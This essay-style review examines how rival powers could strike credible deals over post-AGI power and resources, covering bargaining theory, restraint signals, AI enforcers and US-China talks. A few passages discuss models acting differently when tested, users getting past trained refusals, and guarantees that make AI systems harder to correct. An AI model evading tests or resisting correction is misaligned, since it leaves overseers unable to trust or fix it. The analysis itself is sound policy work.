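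Overconfidence is more likely to prevent an agreement when the parties are less averse to risk. If two rivals have square-root utility, which makes them somewhat risk-averse, they cannot agree on any split when each puts its own chance of winning at 75%. If their utility is linear, so that they are indifferent to risk, they cannot agree when each thinks itself even slightly more likely to win than to lose. The argument is therefore strongest when the parties are very afraid of losing, and weakest for confident rulers who would stake everything on winning.

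Some evidence suggests that the race between the United States and China is still open. *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology gap* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile". But the quality of today's models is only one factor that would decide the race, and a narrow gap doesn't mean that each side has an even chance.

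A harder problem is that one side may know something the other doesn't. Moorhouse's proof that waiting is worse than agreeing early assumes that both sides update their estimates on the same information. A government that secretly knows it is far ahead would refuse an even split, so a government that eagerly proposes one may be revealing that it expects to lose. Insurers have the same problem with customers who seek cover because they already know they are likely to make a claim.

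AI makes such secrets easier to keep. Another chapter of the Perry World House volume points out that missiles can be counted, while progress in AI is embedded in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. It presents this ambiguity as a danger because states that cannot judge a rival's strength or intentions tend to assume the worst. Moorhouse's deals work best when the parties know a lot about each other's programmes but still cannot tell who will win. Inspections could help create these conditions, but they could also reveal that one side is far ahead, which would remove most of the reason for a deal.

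### Whether early terms would be fairer

Moorhouse also thinks early deals would reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining strength. The argument draws on the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that people who maximise their expected utility behind the veil would choose the arrangement with the greatest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that they would instead protect whoever ends up worst off. Two powers that don't know which of them will win are in a somewhat similar position, because each has to consider how it would fare under the terms if it lost. Once the winner is known, the terms depend mainly on what each side could get without a deal.

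As Moorhouse acknowledges, the veil of ignorance is only partial. The parties know who they are, and they may know that one of them is more likely to win. Even if their odds are equal, ignorance alone doesn't produce an equal split, since both sides would prefer any division between 1% and 99% to the race. The choice among those divisions has to depend on something else, which could be patience, skill at bluffing or a sense that half is fair. Uncertainty makes an equal division acceptable to both sides, which is a weaker result than Moorhouse's comparison with the veil suggests.

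People outside the bargain don't get to negotiate behind the veil of ignorance, but Moorhouse gives two reasons why they might prefer two or more powers to one. First, a single autocrat could impose narrow values on everybody and leave them nowhere to escape to, while two systems would let people compare them and might compete in healthy ways. Second, anyone unsure which moral views are right should be reluctant to stake the whole future on one set of values. If several sets survive, their supporters can also make moral trades, in which each side gives up something it cares little about in return for something it values more.

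These benefits depend on how the powers behave. Two states would give outsiders a choice if they let people move between them, but not if they agreed to return each other's refugees. Co-rulers of a single state offer even less choice, since they may divide ministries or revenues while everyone else lives under both rulers. Myerson's oligarchs also had no reason to look after outsiders. Two powers seem safer for outsiders than one, but much of the advantage disappears if they act as a cartel.

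Moorhouse thinks the strongest worry about early deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough to do so. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Moorhouse suggests limiting how much parties can commit and allowing deals that were clearly misjudged to be cancelled. He regards power-sharing between great powers, with such safeguards, as the most promising kind of early deal, but also the hardest to bring about.

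### Sharing values instead of resources

Moorhouse posted a summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. A commenter, OscarD, replied that dividing the universe between two camps could lead to war, threats and a wasteful race for resources. OscarD would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together and let it decide how to use everything.

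In the simpler version, the joint AI would contain a "moral parliament" in which each country's values had some influence. OscarD thinks a single agent weighing several moral views could arrange trades among them more easily than two separate agents. In the more ambitious version, the two countries would agree on some basic moral principles, or just on a process of moral reflection. They would train the system on a shared curriculum of Western and Chinese texts, then let it act as it saw fit.

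The ambitious version makes agreement easier when the parties are confident in their ideals. Suppose two powers value resources linearly, and each is 80% sure that honest reflection would vindicate its own ideals. Each then values the joint AI at 8,000 units, compared with 5,000 from an even split. They cannot both be right, but both would sign, even though they would gain nothing from an agreement to divide the resources. This works only for parties that sincerely believe in their ideals. A ruler who only wants to stay in charge has no reason to expect an impartial process to choose him, so the proposal suits ideological states better than most individual rulers.

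A joint AI could also enforce its own settlement and would remove one motive for racing. OscarD concedes that the idea is far outside what politicians would currently consider, but doesn't think it much less feasible than Moorhouse's proposal. The main weakness of a joint AI is that it gives up the protection of having more than one system. If the shared training went wrong, nobody would have an independent power to turn to. The two sides would also have strong reasons to fight over what the AI is taught, since that might decide the result.

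Moorhouse describes a more limited way to trade on moral beliefs, in which the parties keep their own resources but agree to transfer some depending on what later reflection concludes. In one example, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is true, in which case each unit of resources would do a hundred times as much good. Ben doesn't care whether it is true. Without a trade, each would have 50 units either way. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his if the theory proves correct, and Ava promises Ben 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ava's expected moral impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4. An AI that both trusted could judge whether the theory is correct, although they would have to negotiate over which AI to ask and how to phrase the question. If the two powers have equal resources, each can at most double its resources in the case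 it cares about, because neither can buy more than the other owns.

Another reader, Owen Cotton-Barratt, questioned whether the parties should settle so much in advance. He suggested that they could agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. Michael Dickens, also a reader, objected to the joint AI. He argued that if the two countries were willing to cooperate that closely, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe.

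A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post went further than Cotton-Barratt and proposed that some kinds of agents might not need a signed agreement. After the race, a sufficiently thoughtful winner might compensate the loser because they would have agreed to that beforehand. But a power that fears losing everything cannot rely on its rival being that thoughtful. A reader of Forethought's newsletter version doubted that the stronger side would honour even a signed deal, since many powerful parties in history have not.

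## The case that such promises would still not be believed

A state that won the AI race outright would have little to fear from breaking its word. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest ask how such a state could reassure its rivals beforehand, using the United States as their example. If other governments expected American AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, they might fear for their countries' survival and attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. The United States could make such an attack less likely by promising not to "trample" them, that is, not to use its advantage to threaten another country's survival. The promise would serve American interests, because a preventive war with a near-equal would do great damage even to the winner.

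Under this promise, the stronger side would concede much less than under Moorhouse's even split. It would have to leave its rivals alone but not give them anything. Patell and Guest still think it would be hard to make the promise credible to a rival that was certain the United States would gain the advantage.

### Why a promise loses force

One reason is the power shift problem, in which a penalty that deters a state today may look trivial once that state is dominant. In the earlier example of a rising A and a declining B, A could save 360 by breaking its promise of an equal split. Even if A staked all of the present output of 100 as a deposit, it would still gain 260 by cheating. A's past good conduct is also weak evidence that it will keep its promise, because other states could still punish it at the time.

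The other reason is that leaders and their aims change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Standard models of how states signal their intentions assume each state has a fixed "type", which here means how much it would want to exploit an advantage. But governments lose office, and officials who mean well today may want more as domination becomes possible. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival may assume the worst.

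An autocrat may rule for decades, so his rivals need not worry about the next election, but they do have to worry about his heir, and that he might change his mind with no colleague able to restrain him. Foreign governments may not regard company heads as independent. Chinese military researchers linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to American state power in general. A rival that thinks this way would give little weight to a company's promise unless the government backed it.

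### How large the penalty must be

Patell and Guest adapt a model that Fearon published in 1997. In their version, one actor, A, is on course to dominate another, B, and promises restraint. B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B does not attack, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. Only an aggressive A would gain from dominating B, but B cannot tell whether A is aggressive or restrained.

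Suppose each side would lose 20 in a preventive war. If A dominated B, B would lose 100 and an aggressive A would gain 60. A has also arranged to suffer a penalty, m, if it breaks its promise.

| Outcome | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B starts a preventive war | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| A breaks its promise and dominates B | −m | 60 − m | −100 |
| A keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

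If the penalty m is 30, an aggressive A still gains 30 by breaking its promise. B should then attack if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that A is aggressive. Once m reaches 60, even an aggressive A has no reason to break the promise, and B can leave A in peace without knowing its intentions. In general, the penalty is large enough if V_D ≤ m, where V_D is what domination is worth to an aggressive A. If advanced AI raised V_D to 600, m would have to rise to 600 too.

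B learns nothing about A's intentions from the promise itself. An aggressive A that refused to promise would face a war and lose 20, so it will promise whatever a restrained A would. The exception is an aggressive A that would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects B to catch up. If the penalty were at least 80, it would refuse to promise, and B would know that A was aggressive.

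### Where a penalty could come from

A government can create a penalty for breaking its promise by making the promise in public and so risking its reputation, which political scientists call tying hands. But voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country gains. Other states normally punish a state that cheats in later dealings, but a dominant state may no longer need to deal with them. Patell and Guest expect some penalty to remain, because a country might prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough.

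Congress could make breaking a promise more damaging for a president by taking firmer control over the use of force, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, or is expected by the president to do so. A first strike with AI weapons might fall outside that definition because it might involve no soldiers and end within days. Existing law also lets a president restrict notice of some covert operations to eight members of Congress, and the rest could remain uninformed indefinitely. A ruler with no legislature cannot bind himself this way. His nearest equivalent is Myerson's court of captains, which automation would also weaken.

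Sunk costs are costs that A bears at the start whatever it does later. They can show resolve, as when a state mobilises its army in a crisis, but they are poor evidence of restraint, because an aggressive state will accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. In the example, a restrained A would accept a cost of at most 20 to avoid the war, because beyond that it would be better off fighting. An aggressive A would accept up to 80, since it would avoid losing 20 and later gain 60.

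Installment costs fall due later, but A has to pay them whatever it does. The political scientist Kai Quek gives the example of maintaining a military base in a country that one has promised to defend. An aggressive A would keep up the payments until it was ready to attack. A government that funded years of research on making AI systems follow their written rules would incur both sunk and installment costs. But governments and developers want obedient systems anyway, so rivals would learn little from the spending.

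A reducible cost is one that A pays at the start and can later recover. In Quek's example, a state that builds bomb shelters recovers part of the cost if it goes to war, because it loses fewer people. Patell and Guest reverse this, so that A recovers the cost by keeping the peace. For example, A could leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it by attacking. As with tying hands, the amount A would lose must be at least as large as its gain from domination, but a deposit does not depend on voters or foreign opinion to be effective. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising kinds of signal. Size is again the difficulty, because a deposit that is politically acceptable today could be trivial to a country that advanced AI had made vastly richer.

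Punishment by an AI enforcer with its own weapons would also not depend on anyone's opinion. But the enforcer would solve the power shift problem only while it remained stronger than A.

The model can also include changes of leadership. Suppose B fully trusts A's present leaders but sees a probability p that aggressive ones will be in charge when A gains its advantage. B then loses 100p on average by waiting and 20 by going to war, so it attacks if p is above 20%. In general, B holds back only if p ≤ c/V_B, where c is what B loses by going to war and V_B is what it loses if A dominates it. If each new government had a 5% risk of being aggressive, the risk that at least one of five would be aggressive is about 23%.

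This calculation assumes that the new leaders would break the promise despite the penalty. If the penalty exceeded even their gain from domination, the change of leadership would not matter. A large enough penalty could therefore solve both problems, but it would have to deter the most ambitious leader the country might ever have.

### Removing the option to attack

A state could instead try to make an attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate other countries, such as designing overwhelming new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them, even when their operator orders it. If another country were sure of the guarantee, it would no longer have to judge anyone's intentions.

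Developers cannot yet offer either version reliably. Dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to suppress them. Users have often gotten models to do things their developers trained them to refuse, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away.

Even a guarantee that worked would be hard to prove. An inspector who finds no dangerous ability in a model may have run the wrong tests, or the model may behave differently when tested. The United States would have to show that none of its known systems could or would help it overpower a rival, and also that it had no secret systems. To rule out hidden data centres, it might have to account for much of the computing power in the country. Full openness about the known systems could also teach rivals how to build their own.

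Even a system that refused all military work could make a scientific discovery that people then turned into a weapon without its help. A guarantee that covered this possibility would have to restrict much useful research.

AI systems also help develop their successors, so a guarantee built into one system is worth little if that system helps build another without it. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system would help create the next only if the next carried the same guarantee. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing the guarantee on. The guarantee then has an 81% chance of surviving four generations and a 77% chance of surviving five. If losing the guarantee meant an attack, B, which can tolerate a 20% risk, would stop trusting the arrangement at the fifth generation.

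Even if it worked perfectly, the rule would also make AI systems harder to correct. People who want to prevent accidents with powerful AI generally want to be able to change a system's goals to correct mistakes, and a guarantee that bound every later generation would remove some of that ability by design. The same technique could also preserve malicious or badly chosen principles as firmly as it preserved respect for other countries' sovereignty.

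### When the terms no longer fit the world

Parties who act in good faith can still end up in a dispute because the world has changed since they made their agreement. For example, a shopkeeper might take a long lease on a neon sign, only for a war to bring a ban on lighting at night. This problem is worse for agreements made before advanced AI. The parties can write a clause for each outcome they anticipate, even if they don't know which will occur, but not for outcomes that nobody has thought of. Terms that seem clear today may also have no clear meaning in a very unfamiliar world.

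Suppose two powers agree to own equal numbers of AI chips, and one of them then invents a far better computer that doesn't use chips. The inventor has kept to the letter of the agreement, but its rival has lost the equality it agreed to. If they disagree about what the agreement now requires, the stronger side's reading will probably prevail. A rival that foresees this has reason to doubt the promise even if it thinks the other side is honest.

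Contract law offers several ways to deal with surprises. The parties can use a broad standard, such as "reasonable", whose application depends on the circumstances. They can also agree to renegotiate after certain events, give one party an option, or let a third party settle disputes. Courts sometimes release people from a contract when circumstances have changed drastically, and treaty law has a similar doctrine. Most of these tools bind the parties to accept decisions that somebody will make later, with better knowledge and within limits that the original agreement sets.

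Flexible terms give the stronger party a way to escape its promises. The winner of an AI race could declare that circumstances had changed, or intimidate the arbitrator. Rigid terms would be safer but could have absurd results. Flexible terms therefore make sense mainly where the parties can find a judge whom the winner cannot control. Company heads may still find one in the ordinary courts, but great powers and co-rulers would first have to create one.

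### How much reassurance a rival needs

Patell and Guest reply that rivals will probably not face the hardest case. A government may doubt that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will gain it, or that Americans would use it to destroy other states. It needs only enough reassurance to make waiting better than war.

Suppose B thinks there is an 80% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that A will gain it if so, and a 60% chance that A would then use it against B. The combined risk is about 29%, and B can tolerate only 20%, so it attacks. If A's measures lower the chance that it would use the advantage to 40%, the combined risk falls to about 19% and B waits, although it is still far from sure of A's intentions. If B were certain that A would gain the advantage, A would have to lower that chance to 20%.

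Several weak measures might therefore work in combination even if none would be enough alone. Regular diplomacy could also renew the reassurance as governments change. If B expects to catch up within a few years, A's promise only has to hold until then.

This argument is good for the early part of a race but weakens as A pulls ahead, because B's doubts about A's capabilities fade just as B's last chance to attack is passing. Some measures could make those doubts fade sooner. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons programmes might lead rivals to think such weapons are close, though they think the benefits probably outweigh this risk. Partial reassurance is also better suited to preventing a war than to securing a lasting division of resources, since a promise that holds for a few years does not protect the weaker side's share afterwards.

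### Whether leaders would want a shared system

Leaders could believe that a pact would hold and still refuse to sign it. Friedman makes this objection to the AI Futures Project's scenario in a July 2026 essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers of superintelligence and still prefer a weaker AI industry of their own to a stronger international consortium, because the consortium would expose sensitive research, constrain military development and weaken the Communist Party's control.

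This could prevent a deal even where both sides would gain from one. In the earlier $100 example, an even split is worth $20 more to each side than fighting. If each leader sees submitting to a shared system as a loss of more than $20, no division will satisfy both, however well the system works. A single ruler might value sole control even more, because a machine that can refuse his orders could also protect people who want to remove him.

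Friedman also thinks the two governments want incompatible terms. The scenario gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Monitoring can help show whether a state has broken the terms, but it cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting them as technology, leaders and relative power change. An enforcer strong enough to make both governments comply would solve that problem, but they would first have to agree to submit to it.

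Friedman's evidence about Chinese preferences is official policy, which supports international AI safety but also stresses sovereignty and self-reliance. This evidence does not show how much capability or safety Beijing would give up for control. According to Friedman, the scenario's authors individually give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and they estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

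Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, and concessions that either side could reverse. Such an agreement would suit a declining power better than a small pact that disarmed it before settling what share it would get later. But a right to withdraw leaves the commitment problem unsolved, because the rising side can leave once it is strong enough.

### What the United States and China have agreed

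The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have agreed on nothing close to a binding division of power. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to launch new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They signed nothing on AI guardrails, according to Stan (2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

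The first session took place in September, during trade consultations in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, but the talks did not cover export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). When President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

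In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Their dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to let any major military operation begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety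 cooperation*, 2026). By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

In Fearon's terms, the incident channel and the exchange of testing methods deal with missing information. They make each side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, but they don't penalize a side that breaks its word. The agreement on military decisions is closer to a commitment, but it would be hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for human approval may look the same from outside as one that doesn't.

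That agreement could also conflict with proposals for an AI enforcer. Neyman's night watchman would destroy an invader's weapons on its own authority, which is the kind of autonomous military action that Bessent said the two presidents had ruled out. The presidents would have to exempt it or require a human to approve each use of force, in which case either government might try to bribe or threaten that person.

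## The case that enforcement would make an unequal division permanent

Supporters of AI enforcement concede that a settlement would serve whoever held power when it was made. If those parties had bad aims, the enforcer would preserve those aims along with the peace. Leaders whose AI systems obeyed them personally, rather than their countries, could take everything from everyone else, divide it among themselves and rely on the enforcer to maintain the division. This danger grows as enforcement improves, because a pact that nobody can enforce eventually collapses.

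### How bargaining power becomes a share

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what each of two people should expect to get when several deals would benefit both. He assumed that both are rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. He also set four conditions on the answer. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) restate them in plain terms in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. Changing the scale used to measure a person's utility must not change the result. No other possible deal may be better for both. Removing a deal they would not have chosen must not change the result. And if their situations are exactly alike, they must do equally well.

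Only one rule meets all four conditions. Take each side's gain in utility over its fallback, multiply the two gains together, and choose the division that makes the product largest. If A receives x out of a total T, that means maximising

[u_A(x) − d_A] × [u_B(T − x) − d_B],

where u_A and u_B are the two sides' utilities and d_A and d_B are the utilities of their fallbacks.

In Moorhouse's race at even odds, each power's fallback was worth 100 units, and this rule would split the 10,000 units equally. Suppose instead that A has an 80% chance of winning everything and B has a 20% chance, with the loser again left with 1 unit. If utility is log₁₀ of the units, the race gives A an average utility of 3.2, which is worth the same as a guaranteed 1,585 units. It gives B an average of 0.8, worth about 6 units. The Nash solution is the x that maximises

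[log₁₀(x) − 3.2] × [log₁₀(10,000 − x) − 0.8].

The answer is about 7,850 units for A and 2,150 for B. Their gains in utility are then 0.69 and 2.53, with a product of 1.76, while an equal split would give a product of only 1.45. The same calculation at other odds gives these shares:

| A's chance of winning | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
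| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 7,850 | 2,150 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 8,850 | 1,150 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9,850 | 150 |

B gets a smaller share because it gains much more from having a deal than A does. Suppose A insists on 7,850 units at 80/20 odds while B insists on half. A would accept up to a 28% risk that the talks collapse rather than give way, but B would accept only 13%, because a collapse would be a disaster for it.

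Other rules give different numbers. If the two sides split the surplus equally in units, B would get 4,211 units at the same odds. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that a different set of four conditions also leads to a single solution. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for, which here means about 7,400 units for A and 2,600 for B. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but all three rules give more to the side that is ahead on the day of signing, and an enforcer would then hold both sides to that day's ratio indefinitely.

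### Why the parties would arm before signing

Nash's first paper covered only cases in which neither person can affect the other without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where threats can play a role. In these cases, each side chooses what it will do if the talks fail, knowing that both sides' choices will determine the bargain. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes the result as the equilibrium of a "threat game". At that equilibrium, neither side can get a better bargain by changing its threat.

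Take the earlier $100 example, in which fighting is worth $30 to each side. When both sides value money in proportion to its amount, the Nash solution gives them equal gains, so each gets $50. Now suppose that A can spend $6 on a weapon that it would use if the talks failed. Using it would cost B another $30 and A another $10. The fallbacks drop to $20 for A and nothing for B, and the bargain moves to $60 for A and $40 for B. A comes out $4 ahead after paying for a weapon that it never fires. B can build the same weapon, which gives these results:

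| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 54 |
| A arms | A 54, B 40 | A 44, B 44 |

Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and end up with the same even split, having wasted $12 between them. In general, a party gains from a threat that would hurt its rival more than itself, provided the weapon costs less than the better terms are worth.

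The threat works only if B believes that A would fire a weapon that costs A $10 to use. As Harsanyi put it in Kuhn and colleagues, games of this type let players make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements. AI could make both possible, because a machine that can bind a ruler to a treaty could also bind him to a ruinous act of revenge. Rivals who doubt that the ruler would carry out the threat himself might still believe that the machine would.

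The prospect of a permanent settlement also makes an advantage worth more. By the table of odds, if A raises its chance of winning the race from 80% to 90% before signing, it gains about 1,000 units, a tenth of the total, even though the race never takes place. The AI Futures Project's space supplement to *AI 2040* warns that people who expect bargaining power to determine their share of the future will spend the intelligence explosion competing for advantage when they should be cooperating to reduce risk.

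States would seek advantages over one another through weapons and computing power. Co-rulers might prefer private guards or compromising files on one another, which are cheaper and harder to count. A freeze on new threats would save both sides money, but it would also make the existing gap between them permanent, so the side that is behind has reason to refuse a freeze until it catches up.

### Whether unequal parties can reach a fair agreement

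Philosophers who derive moral or political rules from an imagined contract have long argued about where the bargaining should start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their "initial situation" corresponds to what bargaining theory calls the no-agreement position, or fallback. The 80/20 bargain is fair if both sides only have to prefer it to their fallbacks, but it may not be if the fallbacks themselves must also be fair.

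Buchanan (1975), in *The Limits of Liberty*, starts from the existing distribution of power. Without law, people divide their effort between producing goods, guarding them and stealing from others, and they adjust the mix until nobody can gain by changing it. Buchanan calls the outcome the "natural distribution". Guarding and stealing produce nothing, so everyone can gain from an agreement to disarm. In one illustration, respect for agreed rights raises A's utility from 9 to 19 and B's from 2 to 7.

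Buchanan allows for an unequal starting point. When some people are strong enough to seize nearly everything that others produce, the agreement to disarm may resemble a contract of slavery, in which the weak work for the strong and keep slightly more than they need to survive. The weak can also gain from their ability to do harm. Someone who lives better by raiding than by working won't accept property rights until the richer party hands over some of its goods. A poor state with nuclear weapons could demand payment for the same reason.

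Buchanan wrote, "We start from here, from where we are," but denied that this was a defence of the status quo. He argued that any change must begin from existing rights because there are no others. This is a persuasive account of what the parties will accept, but it gives B no ground to complain about its 2,150 units, however A got ahead.

*Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) rejects both Buchanan's starting point and the use of threats to set the fallbacks. Its "proviso", which applies before the bargaining begins, forbids people to better themselves by making others worse off. Lehning's *Right Constraints?* quotes Gauthier's reason, which is that fair procedures "yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". Gauthier holds that the parties must have rights before they can bargain, rather than getting them from the agreement as Buchanan proposes.

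The proviso would exclude A's $6 weapon, but its effect on the 80/20 bargain is less clear. Each power in Moorhouse's race starts with 10 units, and the loser falls to 1. If that happens because the winner plunders the other 9, the proviso would forbid it. But letting the loser keep all 10 units raises B's share under the Nash solution only from about 2,150 to 2,200, because nearly all of A's advantage comes from its better chance of reaching resources that nobody yet owns. The proviso would help B much more if taking almost all of those resources also counted as making B worse off. It might count, since Gauthier derives the proviso from John Locke's condition that people who take things from nature leave "enough, and as good" for others.

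Gauthier also gives the strong a practical reason to respect the proviso. He argues that when one side seizes the other's goods before offering a deal, their cooperation tends to be unstable and depends on props such as ideology or one side's superior technology. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post on the book, quotes the victim's reply to such an offer: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." A reliable AI enforcer would be a very strong prop, because it would work without B's willing compliance. A would then lose its practical reason to offer B a fair deal.

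Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objects to rewarding threats at all, writing that "to each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness." He uses an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and each can hear the other. Matthew would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke prefers silence to both playing. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless of what Luke does, and Braithwaite's analysis gives him 26 evenings of playing to Luke's 17. Rawls points out that if Matthew were instead a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the same reasoning would let him play whenever he liked.

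Rawls did not dispute game theory as a description of how rational egoists behave, so he had no reason to reject the 7,850 units as a prediction. Under his own test, people commit to general principles for judging complaints before they know how those principles will affect them. Rawls compares this to designing a system in which an enemy will assign you your place. He applies the idea to nations and firms as well as individuals. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes Rawls's later requirement that a fair agreement eliminate bargaining advantages that build up over time through social and historical tendencies.

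Defenders of hard bargaining can answer that the parties will support a rule only if each does better with it than without it. A would refuse terms that left it with less than 1,585 units, however fair they were. But A would still gain from an equal split, so this objection only limits how far the terms can move in B's favour. A more serious difficulty is that Rawls assumed people so nearly equal in power that nobody could normally dominate the others. That makes his principle a good standard for criticising a settlement between unequal rivals, but the principle gives the stronger rival no motive to adopt it.

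### People who never signed

Two powers could divide everything equally between themselves and still treat everybody else badly. Nash's conditions depend only on the bargainers' own preferences, so a deal between two rulers can be efficient in his sense even if it ruins a billion people, as long as neither ruler minds. Buchanan's defence of unequal bargains doesn't justify such a deal either, because it depends on the consent of the people the bargain binds, and here only the rulers have consented.

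Suppose two co-rulers collect 100 in revenue each year. They spend 30 on schools and pensions because strikes and riots would otherwise cost them 40, and they split the remaining 70 equally. Once machines do the work and guard the palaces, strikes and riots cost the rulers nothing. If they don't care about their subjects, they can divide all 100, and each ruler's income rises from 35 to 50. The enforcer has no breach to punish, because the rulers' agreement never covered the 30 spent on the public.

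When the principals are states, the outcome depends partly on whom their governments represent. Voters in a democracy have some say in a treaty their government signs, but people in smaller countries have none. *How to make the future better* argues that even democratic countries could become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour, so having elections when the treaty is signed may protect citizens only for a time. Two company heads can divide markets or computing capacity without consulting their customers, but courts can still undo the deal as long as governments remain stronger than the companies. When the principals are co-rulers, no one else has a say even at the start.

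Descendants are outsiders too, and Buchanan accepts that they may feel no duty to keep an agreement they never made. They compare what they have with what they could expect from a new negotiation, and break the rules more often as the gap widens. In Buchanan's example, violations rise from 0.001% of all behaviour to 0.01% between one generation and the next. The community can then spend more on enforcement or renegotiate. Buchanan thought more enforcement might be extremely difficult, which could leave renegotiation as the only practical choice.

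A cheap AI enforcer that operated continuously would change that. It could hold violations at 0.001% for as long as its rules remained in force, however resentful later generations became, and their disobedience would no longer put pressure on anyone to reopen the terms. This seems the most important way AI might make an unequal division permanent, because it requires no malice or technical failure. Buchanan thought that enforcement might ideally be "mechanically programmed" in advance, with the enforcer finding facts and applying penalties but never redefining anyone's rights. That limit would make the enforcer safe for the signatories, but it would also prevent the enforcer from correcting an injustice in the original terms unless the signatories had provided for revision.

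### Who would own the galaxies

In July 2026, the epilogue to *AI 2040* set off an argument about permanent shares. In the epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and can trade them for assets on Earth. Those who were already rich when advanced AI arrived can buy other people's galaxies, and the resulting property rights are permanent. Everyone else forms a permanent underclass, though a rich one by 2026 standards. The AI Futures Project presented this as a tolerable downside of an otherwise wonderful future. One plan in the epilogue would reserve 10% of resources for people who had behaved altruistically.

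One critic replied that the inequality would affect lifespan as well as luxuries. The usable energy in a galaxy limits how long its owner can live and think, so someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. Extra years of life may not lose value as sharply as extra mansions do. If the critic is right, the logarithmic utility in Moorhouse's example would badly understate what the poorer side loses, because it values going from one galaxy to a thousand at only three times as much as going from one to ten.

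The critic also feared that people who expect advanced AI to freeze everyone's position would have reason to take reckless bets before it arrives, and to oppose any safety measure that delays their reward. This would resemble the arms race before an agreement is signed, except that people would be competing for money instead of weapons. The critic expected the promise of 10% for altruists to do little to prevent this, because people facing permanent inequality would focus on accumulating wealth.

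Much depends on whether people would sell their shares. One reader doubted that all the money on Earth could buy out more than a minority of the owners, since each person would start with something like a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. But most Russians sold their privatisation vouchers for very little. The critic proposed banning the sale of these shares, as most countries do with human organs. The space supplement had suggested only a waiting period before people could sell, and called even that somewhat paternalistic. A ban would block some trades that benefit both sides, but it would remove the main way that wealth on Earth turns into permanent wealth in space.

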